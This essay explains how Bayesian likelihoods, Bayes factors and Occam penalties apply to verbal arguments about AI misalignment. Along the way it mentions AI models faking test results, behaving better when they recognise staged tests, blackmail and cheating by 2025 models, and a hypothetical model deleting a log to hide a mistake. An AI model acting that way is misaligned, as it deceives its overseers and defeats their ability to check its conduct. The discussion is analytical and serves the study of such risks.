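# Translating verbal AI risk arguments into likelihood functions

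## Likelihoods, Bayes factors and the cost of vague predictions

People mostly argue about the risks of advanced AI in prose. Some conclude that such systems will be misaligned, meaning they will pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. Others hold that ordinary training methods will usually produce systems with acceptable aims, a view called alignment by default. Bayesian statistics can weigh these views against evidence by starting with a degree of belief in each, then shifting belief towards whichever view made what happened more probable. Prose arguments rarely include the probabilities this requires, so anyone who wants to test one has to supply them, and two careful people can supply different ones.

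Suppose Ruth and Omar both accept this as a fair statement of the worry: "An AI system trained to win human approval will learn to seek approval, whatever its developers meant to teach it." A laboratory then gives a new model a hundred staged chances to fake its results, apparently without risk of discovery, and the model never does. Ruth expected an approval-seeking system to take some of the chances, so she becomes less worried. Omar expected such a system to notice the staging and behave more reliably than an honest but clumsy system would, so he becomes slightly more worried. They agree about the statement and the test result, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

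### Bayes' rule in odds form

A hypothesis's *likelihood* is the probability it gives to what people actually observed. From here on, its *likelihood function* means the probabilities it gives to each outcome they could have observed. These probabilities must add up to one.

Statisticians usually mean something else by "likelihood function". Loredo and Wolpert (2024), in *Bayesian inference*, a tutorial for scientists, call the list of probabilities over possible data a sampling distribution. They use "likelihood function" for what one gets by holding the observed data fixed and varying the hypothesis. One of their examples has 20 trials with the same unknown chance of success in each. If that chance is one half, the probabilities of 0 to 20 successes form a sampling distribution and add up to one. If the result is instead fixed at 13 successes and the chance varies, a chance of 0.5 gives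 that result a probability of about 0.07, and a chance of 0.65 gives it about 0.18. The curve through all such values is the likelihood function, and it need not add up to one. Ronald Fisher, who introduced the term, warned in 1922 that he was not using it as a synonym for probability. For verbal arguments, the list over outcomes needs the most attention, because people disagree about which probabilities to put in it.

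The *prior odds* of two hypotheses are the ratio of their probabilities before the evidence comes in, and the *posterior odds* are the same ratio afterwards. The *Bayes factor* is the likelihood of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under the rival. Write M for misalignment of the kind in Ruth and Omar's sentence, A for alignment by default and E for the evidence. Bayes' theorem states that

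$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(E)}$$

and the same holds with A in place of M. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* singles out as especially hard to evaluate. What remains is the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid A)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(A)}$$

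In words, posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth and Omar both start at even odds of misalignment and both think alignment by default gives an 80% chance of a spotless test, since a well-meaning system might still slip up once in a hundred tries. Ruth takes the sentence about approval to imply a 20% chance of a spotless test. Her Bayes factor is 20/80, or 1 to 4, so her probability of misalignment falls from 50% to 20%. Omar takes it to imply a 95% chance. His Bayes factor is 95/80, a little under 1.2, so his probability of misalignment rises to about 54%. Their results differ only because their lists for the sentence give a spotless test different probabilities.

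A low likelihood does not by itself count against a hypothesis, because only the ratio of likelihoods matters. If a coin is fair, every possible sequence of twenty flips has a probability of less than one in a million. The observed sequence counts against the coin being fair only if some rival hypothesis gave it a higher probability and was plausible enough beforehand to matter.

### The result 51

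Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005) examines the penalty for vague predictions. It distinguishes understanding something in words from understanding it well enough to calculate. Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will be misaligned, builds the essay around an experiment that returns a whole number from 0 to 99, such as the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts, checked every week.

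A precise theory predicts that the price usually ends in 51 and assigns that ending a probability of 90%. The other 10% is spread evenly over the remaining 99 endings, about 0.1% each. A vague theory assigns 90% to "a number in the fifties". If nothing favors one of those numbers over another, each number from 50 to 59 gets 9%.

The price turns out to end in 51. This result had a probability of 90% under the precise theory and 9% under the vague one, so the Bayes factor is 10 to 1 in favor of the precise theory. Someone who began at even odds should now be about 91% confident in it. In conversation, both theories would get credit, since each came with a 90% prediction that came true. The vague theory could not assign 90% to every number in the fifties, because the ten probabilities would add up to 900%.

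Yudkowsky then corrects the prior odds. Suppose that a theory can name either one exact number or one bracket of ten, and that both kinds of theory seem about equally likely to be right. The hundred exact theories then share about the same total probability as the ten bracket theories, so the prior odds of "51" against "the fifties" are 1 to 10. Seeing one 51 multiplies these odds by 10, which makes the two theories equally likely. This agrees with common sense, since a single price of 51 is not enough to tell whether the price stands still or wanders. A second 51 multiplies the odds by 10 again, which favors "51" by 10 to 1.

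Precise predictions are still risky. Had three visits brought 52, 51 and 58, the precise theory would have given that run a probability of roughly one in a million, no better than ignorance spread evenly over all hundred numbers. The vague theory would have given it nearly one in a thousand. Yudkowsky stresses this risk with the example of Lord Kelvin, who used exact physics in the nineteenth century to argue that the Sun could not have burned long enough for natural selection. Kelvin was wrong because physicists did not yet know about nuclear reactions, and the evolutionists were right even though their theory had no quantitative model. A theory that supports only 80% confidence on yes-or-no questions can still give the data a much higher probability than ignorance does if it keeps being right.

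### Marginal likelihood and the Occam penalty

The correction for a hundred exact theories has a more general form. Take the hypothesis "the price repeats some number, and I have no idea which". It contains a hundred exact theories, and to find the probability that it gives to 51 one has to average theirs. One of them gives 90% and the other ninety-nine give about 0.1% each, so the average comes to 1%. An average of this sort, with weights fixed before the data arrive, is a *marginal likelihood*:

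$$P(E \mid H) = \sum_i w_i \, P(E \mid H_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here the H_i are the ways of settling the hypothesis's open details and the w_i are their weights. Loredo and Wolpert treat this weighted sum as a plain application of the law of total probability, and stress that it works like any other likelihood. One can use it directly in a Bayes factor.

The table gives the probability of one 51, and of two in a row, under five hypotheses about the walnuts.

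| Hypothesis | One 51 | 51 twice running |
|---|---|---|
| The price usually ends in 51 | 90% | 81% |
| The price moves about within the fifties | 9% | 0.81% |
| The price usually repeats one number, unknown which | 1% | 0.81% |
| The price moves about within one bracket of ten, unknown which | 1% | 0.081% |
| Every ending is equally likely each time | 1% | 0.01% |

The third and fourth rows repeat Yudkowsky's correction without prior odds between single theories. After one 51, both hypotheses have a likelihood of 1%, so the Bayes factor is 1. After two, it is 10 to 1 in favour of a price that repeats.

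The *Occam penalty*, named after the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation (Occam's razor), is the loss in likelihood a hypothesis suffers when it spreads probability over outcomes that did not occur. The fifties theory put 81% of its probability on nine numbers that did not come up, so its likelihood is a tenth of the 51 theory's. For hypotheses with open details, the standard way to write the penalty is to split the marginal likelihood into the likelihood of the best-fitting version times an "Occam factor". *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026), a review of the subject for physicists, credits this method to Stephen Gull in 1988. For "some number, unknown which", the best version gives 90% and the average is 1%, so the Occam factor is about 1/90.

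Some kinds of vagueness hurt a hypothesis more over time than others. The first result of 51 favors the 51 theory by a factor of about 90 over the hypothesis that the price repeats an unknown number. The second result of 51 barely favors the 51 theory, because the first has already shown which number repeats. Against the hypothesis that the price moves about within the fifties, each result of 51 favors the 51 theory by another factor of 10. Someone who predicts "some definite thing, but I can't tell you what" therefore soon stops falling behind a correct precise rival, whereas someone whose predictions stay broad falls further behind with each result.

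### Why the penalty needs no added taste for simplicity

The penalty in the walnut example arises because each list of probabilities must add up to one, so it requires no preference for simple theories. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three models of the same data. A rigid model puts all its probability on a narrow range and misses the actual result. A very flexible model covers the result but spreads its probability so widely that the result gets little of it. The model in between does best. *Sharpening Ockham's Razor On a Bayesian Strop* (Jefferys and Berger) traces the idea to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. By Fowlie's account, Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch were still applying the razor in 1921 by giving simpler laws higher priors. Several statisticians showed only around 1980 that averaging the likelihood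 over a model's parameters penalises complexity without such priors.

Fowlie works through the example of a falling object. One law for its height has two unknown constants, starting speed and acceleration. A rival law adds a third, which lets the acceleration change over time. The three-constant law contains the two-constant law as a special case, so its best fit can never be worse. Fowlie nevertheless finds that four measurements favour the simpler law by a factor of about 120. The measurements contribute factors of roughly 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2, in that order. The third is the largest because the first two measurements nearly determine the constants of the two-constant law, so it predicts the next height precisely, while the three-constant law still allows a wide range of heights.

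Those figures are based on the assumption that the extra constant could plausibly be as large as about 50 metres per second cubed. If background knowledge limits it to values far below 1, the two laws predict almost the same heights and the Bayes factor is close to 1. The number of constants is the same in both cases, so the penalty comes from the breadth of the predictions, and complexity matters only to the extent that it broadens them.

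This explains how statisticians who dislike Occam's razor can still accept it. *david mackay and occams razor* (2011), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, records an exchange that began with Gelman complaining about all the "Occam-factor stuff" in a textbook by the physicist David MacKay. MacKay replied that he too wanted models "the size of a house" and thought it deluded to favour simple ones for arbitrary reasons. He claimed only that honest Bayesian modelling produces the razor whether the modeller likes it or not. Gelman accepted this for MacKay's example of a curve with adjustable wiggliness. He still objected to calculations that assign, say, a 60% probability to some effect being exactly zero, and he worried that people use the razor as an excuse for crude models.

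The Occam penalty follows from the probabilities each theory gives to the possible results, but the prior odds have to be set separately, and textbooks can mislead on how to do this. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) concludes that, since the Bayes factor handles simplicity, every hypothesis on a list can have the same prior probability. In the walnut case, the hundred exact theories and ten bracketed ones would all get equal shares, and the 51 theory would beat the fifties theory after a single result. But equal shares also mean starting out ten to one confident that the price repeats, which nobody had a reason to believe. Yudkowsky's 1 to 10 comes from first sharing the probability between the two kinds of theory. Either way, the answer depends on how one sorts and describes the possibilities. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about priors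 by comparing them to an equation that looks simple in one coordinate system and messy in another.

### Fixed lists and verbal arguments

So far we have taken the lists as given. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the mathematics takes for granted that "likelihood density functions are fixed properties of a hypothesis". This holds for the walnut theories because he stipulated their numbers, but it usually does not hold for an argument in words. The sentence about approval, for example, contains no probabilities. Deriving the probability of a spotless test from it requires auxiliary assumptions, which connect the argument to the observation, such as whether the model can recognise a staged test or how strongly it wants approval compared with finishing the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about medicine, where a blood count bears on a diagnosis only through claims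 about how each disease affects blood counts. Ruth and Omar hold the same hypothesis but have different lists because they make different auxiliary assumptions.

A *reading* of a verbal argument is one definite list of probabilities assigned to it. Someone unsure which reading is right could take a weighted average over several, which gives a marginal likelihood. People who never choose a reading tend to judge by whether the result seems to fit the argument, and Yudkowsky objects that nothing makes this feeling of fit add up to one across the possible results. He cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who described the logic of the witch trials in 1631. If the accused woman had led a bad life, that proved her guilt, and if she had led a good one, that proved it too, since witches were said to take care to seem virtuous. A believer in misalignment who would have counted faked results as confirmation,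 and who also counts their absence as confirmation, reasons the same way.

Critics can make the opposite mistake. A friend once told Yudkowsky that the fossil record, with its long quiet stretches and sudden changes, was too jagged for standard evolutionary theory. Yudkowsky first argued that the record was smoother than that. Then he asked himself what he would have predicted before seeing it, and found that his understanding of the theory favoured neither smooth nor jagged change. His friend had attributed a prediction to the theory and then refuted it.

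Scientists guard against both mistakes by writing predictions down in advance. Yudkowsky calls this a rule of scientific conduct, not a theorem, since the mathematics assumes that the list of predictions already exists. He suggests that a vast enough intelligence could in principle work out how a person would judge every possible result and scale those judgments to add up to one, though nobody can do so in practice. Writing the list down early would also stop Omar from claiming a failed test as confirmation, because he would have put 95% on a spotless result and left only 5% for everything else. It would not show whether his 95% or Ruth's 20% is what the sentence about approval means, because both lists add up to one and the sentence is compatible with either.

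## Why one verbal claim fits many likelihood functions

Ruth and Omar could accept the same verbal claim and still expect different test results, because an argument does not come with a likelihood function. An *argument* gives reasons for a *hypothesis*, a claim about the world that may be true or false. Someone can find every step convincing and still have no probabilities for what a laboratory will observe.

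### What multiplying the premises gives

The best-known recent argument for misalignment appears in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* condenses it into three premises. First, anything like current training methods will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. Second, what such systems want most is a world that people would find almost worthless. Third, superintelligent systems will be able to get what they want most, because they can take over the world. If all three hold, building superintelligence with current methods leads to that almost worthless world.

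People often put a number on such a chain by giving each premise a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplying. Suppose Ruth and Omar both choose 80%, 70% and 90%:

$$P(1)\,P(2 \mid 1)\,P(3 \mid 1,2) = 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.50$$

This is the probability that all three premises are true. The conclusion is at least this probable, since it could also come true by another route. The 50% is a degree of belief in a hypothesis, so it belongs with the prior odds in Bayes' rule. It is not the probability of anything a laboratory could observe today.

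Suppose a current AI model behaves well through a year of public use. Ruth and Omar both think a model without strange drives had a 90% chance of such a year. Omar gives a model with strange drives a 90% chance as well, since its developers trained it to act friendly. Ruth gives it 30%. If the year bears on the conclusion only through the first premise, Omar's probabilities stay at 80% for that premise and 50% for the whole chain, while Ruth's fall to 57% and 36%. They began with the same three numbers, but those numbers don't determine how to update. A better reason for believing the first premise would have raised the 80% without changing Ruth's 30%.

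### Choices that the words leave open

For example, Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote this sentence as part of the book's central thesis and complain that it comes without testable predictions. Anyone who wants to derive predictions from the sentence has to settle several things that it doesn't specify.

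A claim about whether AI will be "aligned" can fit different likelihood functions because the meaning of "aligned" determines which outcomes the claim covers. In a strict sense, a system is aligned if its preferences are so good that people could safely let it shape the whole future without correcting it. In a looser sense, it is aligned if it follows instructions safely and does not turn on its users. Carlsmith accepts that current methods will probably miss the strict standard, but he thinks systems with quite alien drives might still meet the looser one. He compares them to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough to use even though doctored pictures can fool them in ways that would not fool a person. A model that passes every safety test meets the looser standard, but its preferences could still fail the strict one. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly warn in *Won't AIs care at least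 a little about humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement, that a system that acts nice 95% of the time need not be 95% nice.

Changing one definition can change what a theory implies. *To Be FAIR* (Van Lissa, Peikert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-determination theory, a widely cited account of human motivation. Its proponents first defined intrinsic motivation as doing something purely for the satisfaction it brings. Later they widened the term to cover acts that meet basic needs, such as the need for close relationships. Parents have intrinsic motivation to change a dirty diaper under the new definition but not under the old one.

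The sentence also leaves its scope unclear, because "mature AI" could include today's systems or only much stronger ones. Readers can find support for either scope in Yudkowsky and Soares's writing. On a page of the online supplement about why an AI might pursue something other than its training target, they say the question is what the mechanisms behind a chatbot's good behaviour would pursue in a superintelligence. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they call it a mistake to assume confidently that lessons from current language models will carry over. But on the same page they list cases of blackmail and cheating by models from 2025 and say these look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts, a claim Barnett and colleagues dispute.

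The meaning of the opposing phrase, "alignment by default", varies just as much. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* asks whether aligned AI would result if researchers kept adding data and using whatever works in practice, and gives this about a 10% chance. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* gives about 30%, but describes a specific technique in which developers find human values inside a system's model of the world and direct the system towards them. One sense in *senses of alignment by default* allows for transparency requirements and new legislation, while *alignment will happen by default* describes alignment with developers' intentions as already "basically happening". If models started to behave only after a new law forced companies to fix them, that would fit the sense that allows for legislation but would surprise someone who thought alignment was already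 happening.

Even with the terms fixed, some quantities remain unknown, such as how often a model with strange drives would show them. In a series of 20 tests, a model that fails 1% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one failure, while a model that fails 5% of the time has a 64% chance. The sentence about mature AI doesn't give a failure rate, so a reader has to spread probability over the possible rates.

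Finally, a likelihood function depends on auxiliary assumptions about how drives turn into behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that strange drives lead to helpful behaviour under ordinary conditions but not under odd or high-pressure ones. To derive a likelihood from this, a tester must also assume that a given test is odd enough and that the model does not treat it differently from real use. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a model's assurances that it is friendly because, they argue, its developers trained it until it gave them.

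### The numbers behind probability words

The sentence also contains a probability in words, "vanishingly unlikely". In an older study recounted in *Quantifying the qualities of language*, male employees of the System Development Corporation rated such phrases on a scale from .01 to .99. On average, they put "quite likely" at .79 and "quite unlikely" at .11. If the two phrases were symmetric, "quite unlikely" would have been at .21. Many of the employees declined to rate some words because they found them too ambiguous.

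*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies that asked people to put numbers on a total of 145 terms. On average, "rare" meant 10% and "very likely" meant 84%, but answers varied widely, both between studies and between people in the same study. According to another review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several surveys of the literature suggest that each person uses a word fairly consistently but different people use it differently. One may take "likely" to mean at least 50%, another at least 75%. Some studies cast doubt on even individual consistency, because the same person may read a word differently when the event is common.

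Official scales reduce this variation but don't remove it. According to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. US intelligence guidelines translate "very unlikely" as 5–20%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested these guidelines on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities*.

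These differences matter most when a prediction fails. Suppose one hypothesis calls an event "likely" and a rival gives it a 50% chance. If the event happens, the Bayes factor in favour of the first hypothesis is about 1.3 if "likely" means 66% and 1.8 if it means 90%. If the event does not happen, the factor against that hypothesis is about 1.5 on the 66% reading and 5 on the 90% reading. The gap can be much larger for phrases that describe tiny probabilities. If "vanishingly unlikely" means 1% and the event occurs, the factor against the hypothesis is 50. If it means one in a million, the factor is 500,000.

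Research on "unlikely" suggests that some readers go further still. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes work by Teigen and colleagues, who found that people most often connect "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never occur. For example, people took an "improbable" exam grade to be one that no student had received, rather than one that a few had. Jenkins and colleagues compared "unlikely", "20% chance" and the two together in both orders. When "unlikely" came first, people leaned towards outcomes at the end of the range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers were split about evenly on either side of the correct one. If a reader takes "vanishingly unlikely" to mean zero, a single aligned mature AI would refute the claim, however strong the earlier evidence for it.

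### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose a laboratory gives a current model 20 strange, high-pressure tests and counts how often it acts against its developers' intentions. Here, alignment by default means that the model fails 1% of such tests, so it has an 82% chance of no failures, an 18% chance of one to five, and almost no chance of more. The table gives four lists for the sentence from the book. The numbers are invented, but each list follows from the choice beside it.

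| Reading | Choice that produces it | No failures | 1 to 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | The sentence covers today's models, and any failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally probable | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| Rare slips | As broad, but the failure rate lies between 0% and 10% | 42% | 57% | under 1% |
| Test-aware | As broad, but there is an even chance that the model recognises the tests and behaves perfectly | 52% | 12% | 36% |
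| Future only | The sentence covers only much stronger systems, and its holder shares the other side's view of today's models | 82% | 18% | under 1% |

The broad reading gives every count from 0 to 20 the same probability, 1 in 21. In the second row, the reader changes only the probability distribution over the unknown failure rate, reasoning that strange drives mostly coincide with helpfulness. In the third row, the reader adds an assumption about the tests. In the last row, the reader narrows the scope, so the claim doesn't change what its holder already expected of today's models.

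A clean record favours alignment by default by about 17 to 1 on the broad reading, by 2 to 1 if slips are rare and by about 1.6 to 1 if the model may recognise tests. One to five failures favour misalignment by about 3 to 1 if slips are rare and by 1.3 to 1 on the broad reading, but they favour alignment by default by about 1.5 to 1 if the model may recognise tests. On the future-only reading, which applies the sentence only to future systems, neither result favours either side. Readers of the same sentence who see the model fail one test may therefore update in opposite directions or not at all.

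"Vanishingly unlikely" is the most emphatic phrase in the sentence, but it makes the least difference here. In the table, we take it to mean that there is no real chance that a current model is aligned. If we allow a 5% chance instead, the probability of a clean record under the broad reading rises only from 5% to 9%. The phrase is about the model's preferences, while the laboratory observes behaviour, and the result depends mostly on the assumptions that connect the two.

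### The phonological loop

Memory researchers met the same difficulty decades ago. In the 1970s, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a theory of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. One part of it, which Baddeley called the phonological loop, stores speech sounds as traces that fade within a few seconds unless the person silently repeats the words. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* describes an early finding that supported this theory. People remember lists of long words less well than lists of short ones, but the difference disappears when they cannot silently repeat the words.

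The theory is easy to understand but hard to test. Ecker and Lewandowsky (2012) point out in *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* that the right mix of fading and rehearsal can explain almost any amount of forgetting, because whether people remember or forget the list can always be put down to how much they rehearsed. Getting definite predictions requires writing the theory as a computer model, and there are at least 144 ways to do this, depending on how the modeller makes fading and rehearsal work. Van Lissa and colleagues name three things that Baddeley's description left undefined: how fast a trace decays, what determines whether a person succeeds in recalling it, and in what order people rehearse the items. Six such decisions would be enough to give 144 combinations if four of them had two options each and the other two had three.

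*How the Working Memory with Distributed Executive Control Model Accounts for Task Switching and Dual-Task Coordination Costs* describes one way to turn Baddeley's verbal account of working memory into a program. Each memory trace has a strength between 0 and 1, which the program multiplies by 0.989 at every time step. Rehearsal visits the items in turn and restores a fixed fraction of the strength each has lost. Rehearsal time grows with the square root of the number of syllables. Another modeller could subtract a constant amount at each step, or rehearse the weakest item first, and still be faithful to Baddeley's words, but the predictions would differ.

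Ecker and Lewandowsky report that Klaus Oberauer and Lewandowsky compared computer models of forgetting. In two of them, memory traces fade with time, and one of these two implemented the phonological loop. Both predicted too little forgetting from distracting tasks and too much from delays. A third model, in which memories interfere with one another and time plays no role, fitted the data well. This is good evidence against two implementations of the idea that memories fade. Whether it is evidence against the idea itself depends on how many of the other implementations would have given the same wrong predictions.

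*Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* describes another example, an explanation of how chess experts can memorise a position that someone dictates to them piece by piece. The experts recalled more than 80% of positions from real games and at most 60% of random ones. K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch attributed this ability to a mental structure that matches the 64 squares of the board. Their theory had seemed to explain the gap between real and random positions, but when Fernand Gobet turned it into a program, the program recalled anything from 10% to 100% of either kind, depending on the settings.

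### Whether psychologists should formalise their theories

Many psychologists conclude that researchers should write theories as equations or programs. Doing so can reveal errors in their own reasoning. One theory holds that people forget while a distracting task occupies their attention and repair their memories in the pauses. Its proponents inferred that forgetting depends on the share of time that distractions take up. Ecker and Lewandowsky report that when Oberauer and Lewandowsky programmed the theory, the program reproduced most of the known findings. But the number of distractions mattered even when their share of the time stayed the same, because under heavy load the pauses were too short for a full repair. The proponents had missed this when they worked out the predictions in words.

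Formalising a verbal theory can also show that it works only under special conditions. *Analyzing multidimensional formal dynamic models in psychology* (Cui, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory of panic attacks in which a sense of threat and bodily arousal increase each other. The theory does not specify the mathematical functions that relate them. Donald Robinaugh and colleagues tried several combinations of functions, and only one produced panic attacks. Anyone who accepted the verbal theory because a vicious circle sounds like panic was therefore relying on a choice of functions that the theory did not specify.

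Cui and colleagues name Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann among the psychologists who take the opposite view. One common objection is that a program leaves out the strategies people use when they try to remember something. Ecker and Lewandowsky reply that anything a theorist can state in words, including strategies, can in principle go into a model. This is fair, but Cerracchio, Miletić and Forstmann (2023), in *Modelling decision-making biases*, note that a model cannot account for any factor that its makers did not specify in advance. A verbal theorist can notice such a factor later and add it to the theory. That flexibility is useful while researchers are still working out what a theory should cover, but it also makes the theory hard to refute.

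Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, favours formal models because they expose hidden assumptions and make a theory's scope clear, but he warns that a more precise model is more likely to include a wrong assumption. If its prediction fails, a single study cannot show whether the core idea or one of the added assumptions was wrong. Van Lissa and colleagues add that no notation removes all ambiguity, since even a formula can be interpreted in more than one way. They are more worried about theories that only their original authors can interpret, because such an author can dismiss any unwelcome result by saying that the critics misunderstood.

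Both warnings apply to the sentence about mature AI. A critic who adopts the broad reading and then sees a clean record has strong evidence against an even spread of failure rates from 0% to 100%, but Yudkowsky and Soares never proposed that spread. They may be right to answer that the critic chose the wrong reading, but the answer is worth little unless they say which reading they would have accepted before the test. When a prediction fails, Heck recommends varying the experiment until it becomes clear which assumption was wrong. Memory researchers can do this with another word list, and AI laboratories can do it with other tests on current models. But if the sentence concerns only superintelligent systems, nobody can run the experiment yet.

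## How the chosen reading sets the Occam penalty

Until someone can test a superintelligent system, the evidence has to come from today's models, and how far that evidence counts against a claim depends on the reading. An invented example lets us work out the cost exactly. A team audits a current model ten times and finds one case of serious misconduct, such as deleting a log to hide a mistake. The rival view, alignment by default, here puts the chance of misconduct at 5% in each audit, independently of the others, because well-trained models still go wrong now and then. The single case could have turned up in any of the ten audits, so the rival gives this result a probability of

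$$10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9} \approx 0.315$$

### Three readings of one result

On one reading, the misalignment claim is only about future models, and today's models misbehave as often as the rival hypothesis predicts. This "same for now" reading also gives the data a probability of 0.315, so the Bayes factor is 1.

A second reader takes the broad view and spreads probability evenly over every rate from 0 to 1. Averaging the probability of one case over all those rates gives

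$$\int_0^1 10\,\theta\,(1-\theta)^9\,d\theta = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.091$$

where θ is the misconduct rate. All eleven possible counts, from 0 to 10, get the same 1/11. The Bayes factor is about 3.5 to 1 against the claim.

A third reader takes the claim to mean that a misaligned model misbehaves half the time. The probability of exactly one misbehavior in ten cases is then 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.0098, and the Bayes factor is about 32 to 1 against the claim.

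The full lists show where each reading put its probability.

| Reading | 0 cases | 1 case | 2 cases | 3 cases | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for now (5%, as the rival) | 59.9% | 31.5% | 7.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Diffuse (any rate from 0 to 1) | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 63.6% |
| Sharp at 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 11.7% | 82.8% |

The diffuse reading loses for the same reason that "a number in the fifties" lost to 51. The 50% reading is much more definite but does much worse, because it puts most of its probability on the wrong counts. *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* gives a similar example with the walnuts, a "stupid theory" that puts 90% on endings from 0 to 9. When the ending is 51, this theory scores below the theory that every ending is equally likely.

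### Why the penalty grows with the number of audits

If the team finds five cases in 100 audits, the 5% rate gives that result a probability of 0.18 and the diffuse reading gives it 1/101, a factor of about 18 against the diffuse reading. The factor rose from 3.5 partly because five in 100 matches the 5% rate exactly, while one in ten is double it, and partly because there are more audits. When the count matches 5% exactly, the factor is about 8 for 20 audits, 18 for 100 and 183 for 10,000, so it grows roughly with the square root of the number of audits. The diffuse reading spreads its probability evenly over all possible counts. The number of possible counts grows in proportion to the audits, while the range that a 5% rate makes likely grows only with the square root.

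This can make a Bayes factor favour a rate that a significance test rejects. Suppose 10,000 audits turn up 545 cases. A standard significance test would reject a rate of 5%, because a count at least that far from 500 would occur only about 4% of the time. Yet the Bayes factor favours the 5% rate over the diffuse reading by about 22 to 1, because thousands of cases were just as likely as 545 under the diffuse reading. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) explains that, for a deviation of any fixed number of standard errors from the sharp hypothesis, a large enough sample can make the Bayes factor favour that hypothesis arbitrarily strongly. The same paper constructs priors that are indifferent to sample size, which remove the effect.

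In the audits, a little background knowledge removes most of the penalty. A reader who thinks a misaligned model would misbehave in at most 10% of audits, and who spreads probability evenly over that range, assigns a probability of about 0.094 to finding misconduct in five of 100 audits. The factor against the claim falls from 18 to 1.9. The two readers would still estimate nearly the same misconduct rate after the audits, 5.9% for the diffuse reader and 5.6% for the narrower one. Schad and colleagues warn that a Bayes factor can depend strongly on prior assumptions even when there is enough data to settle an estimate.

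Whether that is a defect depends on where the assumption came from. *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* argues that it is an attractive feature when the range is part of the theory, because theorists often know something about the quantities in their models. If believers in misalignment think that today's models rarely slip, the 10% limit is part of their claim and should affect its score, and a critic who leaves it out is testing a different claim.

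A reader also has to decide whether all models share one unknown rate. Suppose the team audits two models ten times each and finds one case in each. If both models have the same unknown rate, the factor against the diffuse reading is about 4, because the first model's ten audits already make high rates unlikely. If each model has its own unknown rate, the first model's audits give no information about the second model's rate, and the factor is 3.5 × 3.5, or about 12.

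### Averaging over readings

Someone unsure which reading is right can treat the readings as the open details in a marginal likelihood. Write M for the misalignment claim, as before, E for the result and r for a reading. Suppose the readings on the list exclude one another and cover every way in which M could be true. Then the probability of E given M is the sum, over the readings, of the probability that r is right and E happens:

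$$P(E \mid M) = \sum_r P(r \mid M)\,P(E \mid r, M)$$

A reading already fixes the probability of every result, so P(E | r, M) is just P(E | r). Writing w_r for P(r | M) gives

$$P(E \mid M) = \sum_r w_r \, P(E \mid r), \qquad \sum_r w_r = 1$$

The weight w_r is the probability that reading r describes today's models correctly if the claim is true. It has to come from something other than the audit result. With equal weights on the three readings, the claim's likelihood is (0.315 + 0.091 + 0.010)/3, or 0.139, and the Bayes factor is about 2.3 to 1 against the claim.

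No term in the sum can be negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

$$P(E \mid M) \ge w_r \, P(E \mid r) \quad \text{for every } r$$

The average likelihood over N equally weighted readings is therefore at least 1/N of the best reading's likelihood. Being unsure among three readings can lower the claim's likelihood by at most a factor of 3 relative to the best reading, and here the reduction is a factor of 2.3. With unequal weights, the largest possible reduction is one divided by the best reading's weight, so it is a factor of 10 if that reading has a weight of 10%.

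*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* derives the same bound from the problem of sending data in as few bits as possible. A sender with nine codes to choose from can first name the code, then send the message in it. Naming the code takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits, however long the message is. Each bit corresponds to a factor of 2 in probability, so 3.17 bits correspond to the factor of 9.

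The penalty for uncertainty about the reading has a fixed maximum. After the first set of ten audits, the weights are about 76% for "same for now", 22% for the diffuse reading and 2% for the 50% reading. If a second set of ten also turns up one case, the averaged claim predicts that result almost as well as the rival does, and its likelihood falls by only another 5% relative to the rival's. The total factor against the averaged claim is then 2.4, and it can never pass 3 as long as one of the three readings makes the same predictions as the rival.

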